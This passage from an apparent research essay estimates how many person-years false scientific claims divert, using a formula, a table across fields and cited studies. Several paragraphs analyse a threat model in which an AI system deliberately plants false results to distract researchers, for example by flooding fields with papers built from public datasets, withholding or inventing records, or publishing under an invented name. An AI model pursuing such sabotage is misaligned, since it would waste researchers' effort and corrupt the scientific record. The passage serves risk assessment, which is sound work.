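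The damage from false results adds up most when nobody tests them, because researchers don't become wary. If a hundred such results each did as much damage as the average retracted biomedical paper, they would divert up to 250 person-years of research. If only a tenth of the papers citing them depended on the false result, they would divert 25 person-years. Papers by unknown authors would presumably attract fewer citations and divert less effort.

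AI research tools could make quiet falsehoods more effective by raising r. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim as evidence and the claim later reappears as a confirmation. Kuhle calculates when a summary that reports the majority view would be wrong. If 16 of 20 careful papers on a question are right, 13 more papers that all give the same wrong answer would create a wrong majority of 17 to 16. Kuhle is describing honest papers that share one AI model's mistake, but deliberate fakes would have the same effect. A summary tool could counter this by giving less weight to papers of doubtful origin, if it could identify them.

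If AI agents do the building, a false lead uses computing time and perhaps a few hours of human supervision, so k, measured in person-years, could fall sharply.

Ordinary error probably wastes far more research effort than any of the diversions described above. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* reports that mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI. At 2.5 person-years each, a generous figure for a typical paper, those papers alone would have diverted 1,500 person-years.

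### Which fields are most exposed?

You et al. argue that a check's decisiveness matters as much as the effort it takes. They divide the effort by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the result settles the question, so a two-month experiment that scores 0.25 counts as eight months. Checking a proof can take a lot of work but settles the question, while a failed attempt to make an unstable protein leaves room for argument.

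For each field, the table applies the formula to one false claim that attracts moderate interest. The inputs are guesses consistent with the cases and costs above, so only large differences between the totals are meaningful.

| Field | Testing (n × h) | Building (r × L × k) | Total, person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 teams × 2 weeks | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Machine learning, with code | 100 teams × 1 week | 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 | 3 |
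| Materials science | 50 teams × 7 weeks | 2 × 0.5 × 1 | 9 |
| Laboratory biology | 5 teams × 19 weeks | 2 × 2.5 × 2 | 12 |
| Clinical trials | None | 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 |

Materials scientists lose time mostly by testing false claims, and biologists mostly by building on them. Mathematicians lose little if they insist on a formal proof before they start work on a claim. False clinical trial results waste a moderate amount of research time, because few people would repeat a trial just to check it, but the formula leaves out the harm to patients who receive the wrong treatment.

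Fields with large public datasets are especially vulnerable to floods of papers. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes a flood of papers reporting simple associations in NHANES, an American health survey that anyone can download. Such papers had appeared at a steady rate for nearly a decade, then increased about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. Hundreds of them analysed the same pairs of variables. This flood required no invented data, so a distractor could produce a similar one using only real data.

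### No samples, no affiliation and no reputation

An AI system has no material to send to other laboratories, so its claims might not last as long, but laboratories might still rush to test them. The LK-99 team never supplied samples to the Korean committee, and laboratories made their own. Missing records may matter more than missing samples. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which audits of AI-produced research were right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with records of how the work was done. An AI trying to distract researchers could withhold records or invent them, but either would make its claim somewhat less credible.

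Lacking an affiliation is a real obstacle on arXiv, where a newcomer needs an endorser, and a smaller one on servers that check less. It does not hinder a scientist who uses AI as a tool, or an AI system that already analyses data for a respectable laboratory.

An author's reputation strongly affects how readers treat a paper. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent referees the same paper under different names. With a little-known junior co-author as the only named author, 65% of referees recommended rejection. The share fell to 48% when the paper named nobody and to 23% when it named only a Nobel laureate. A striking claim from an unknown author might therefore attract far fewer teams. If it drew a tenth as many, the middle estimate for testing would fall from 7.6 person-years to less than one.

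These objections are strong against an AI system that publishes under an invented name, but weak against falsehoods that enter the literature through honest, established scientists, whose work readers check less as the number of papers grows.

### Which inputs matter most?

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, those with the widest ranges contribute most of the uncertainty. Between the low and high columns, r varies 40-fold and n 20-fold, while h, L and k each vary four- or five-fold. Better figures for how many teams respond to a claim would improve the estimate far more than better figures for how long journals take to retract one.

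The probability that anyone responds is even less certain. The middle estimate of 7.6 person-years assumes that a rush has started. The expected loss from testing is about 0.2 person-years per claim if 3% of well-made striking claims set off a rush, and 4.6 if 60% do. We cannot narrow this range using the known rushes.
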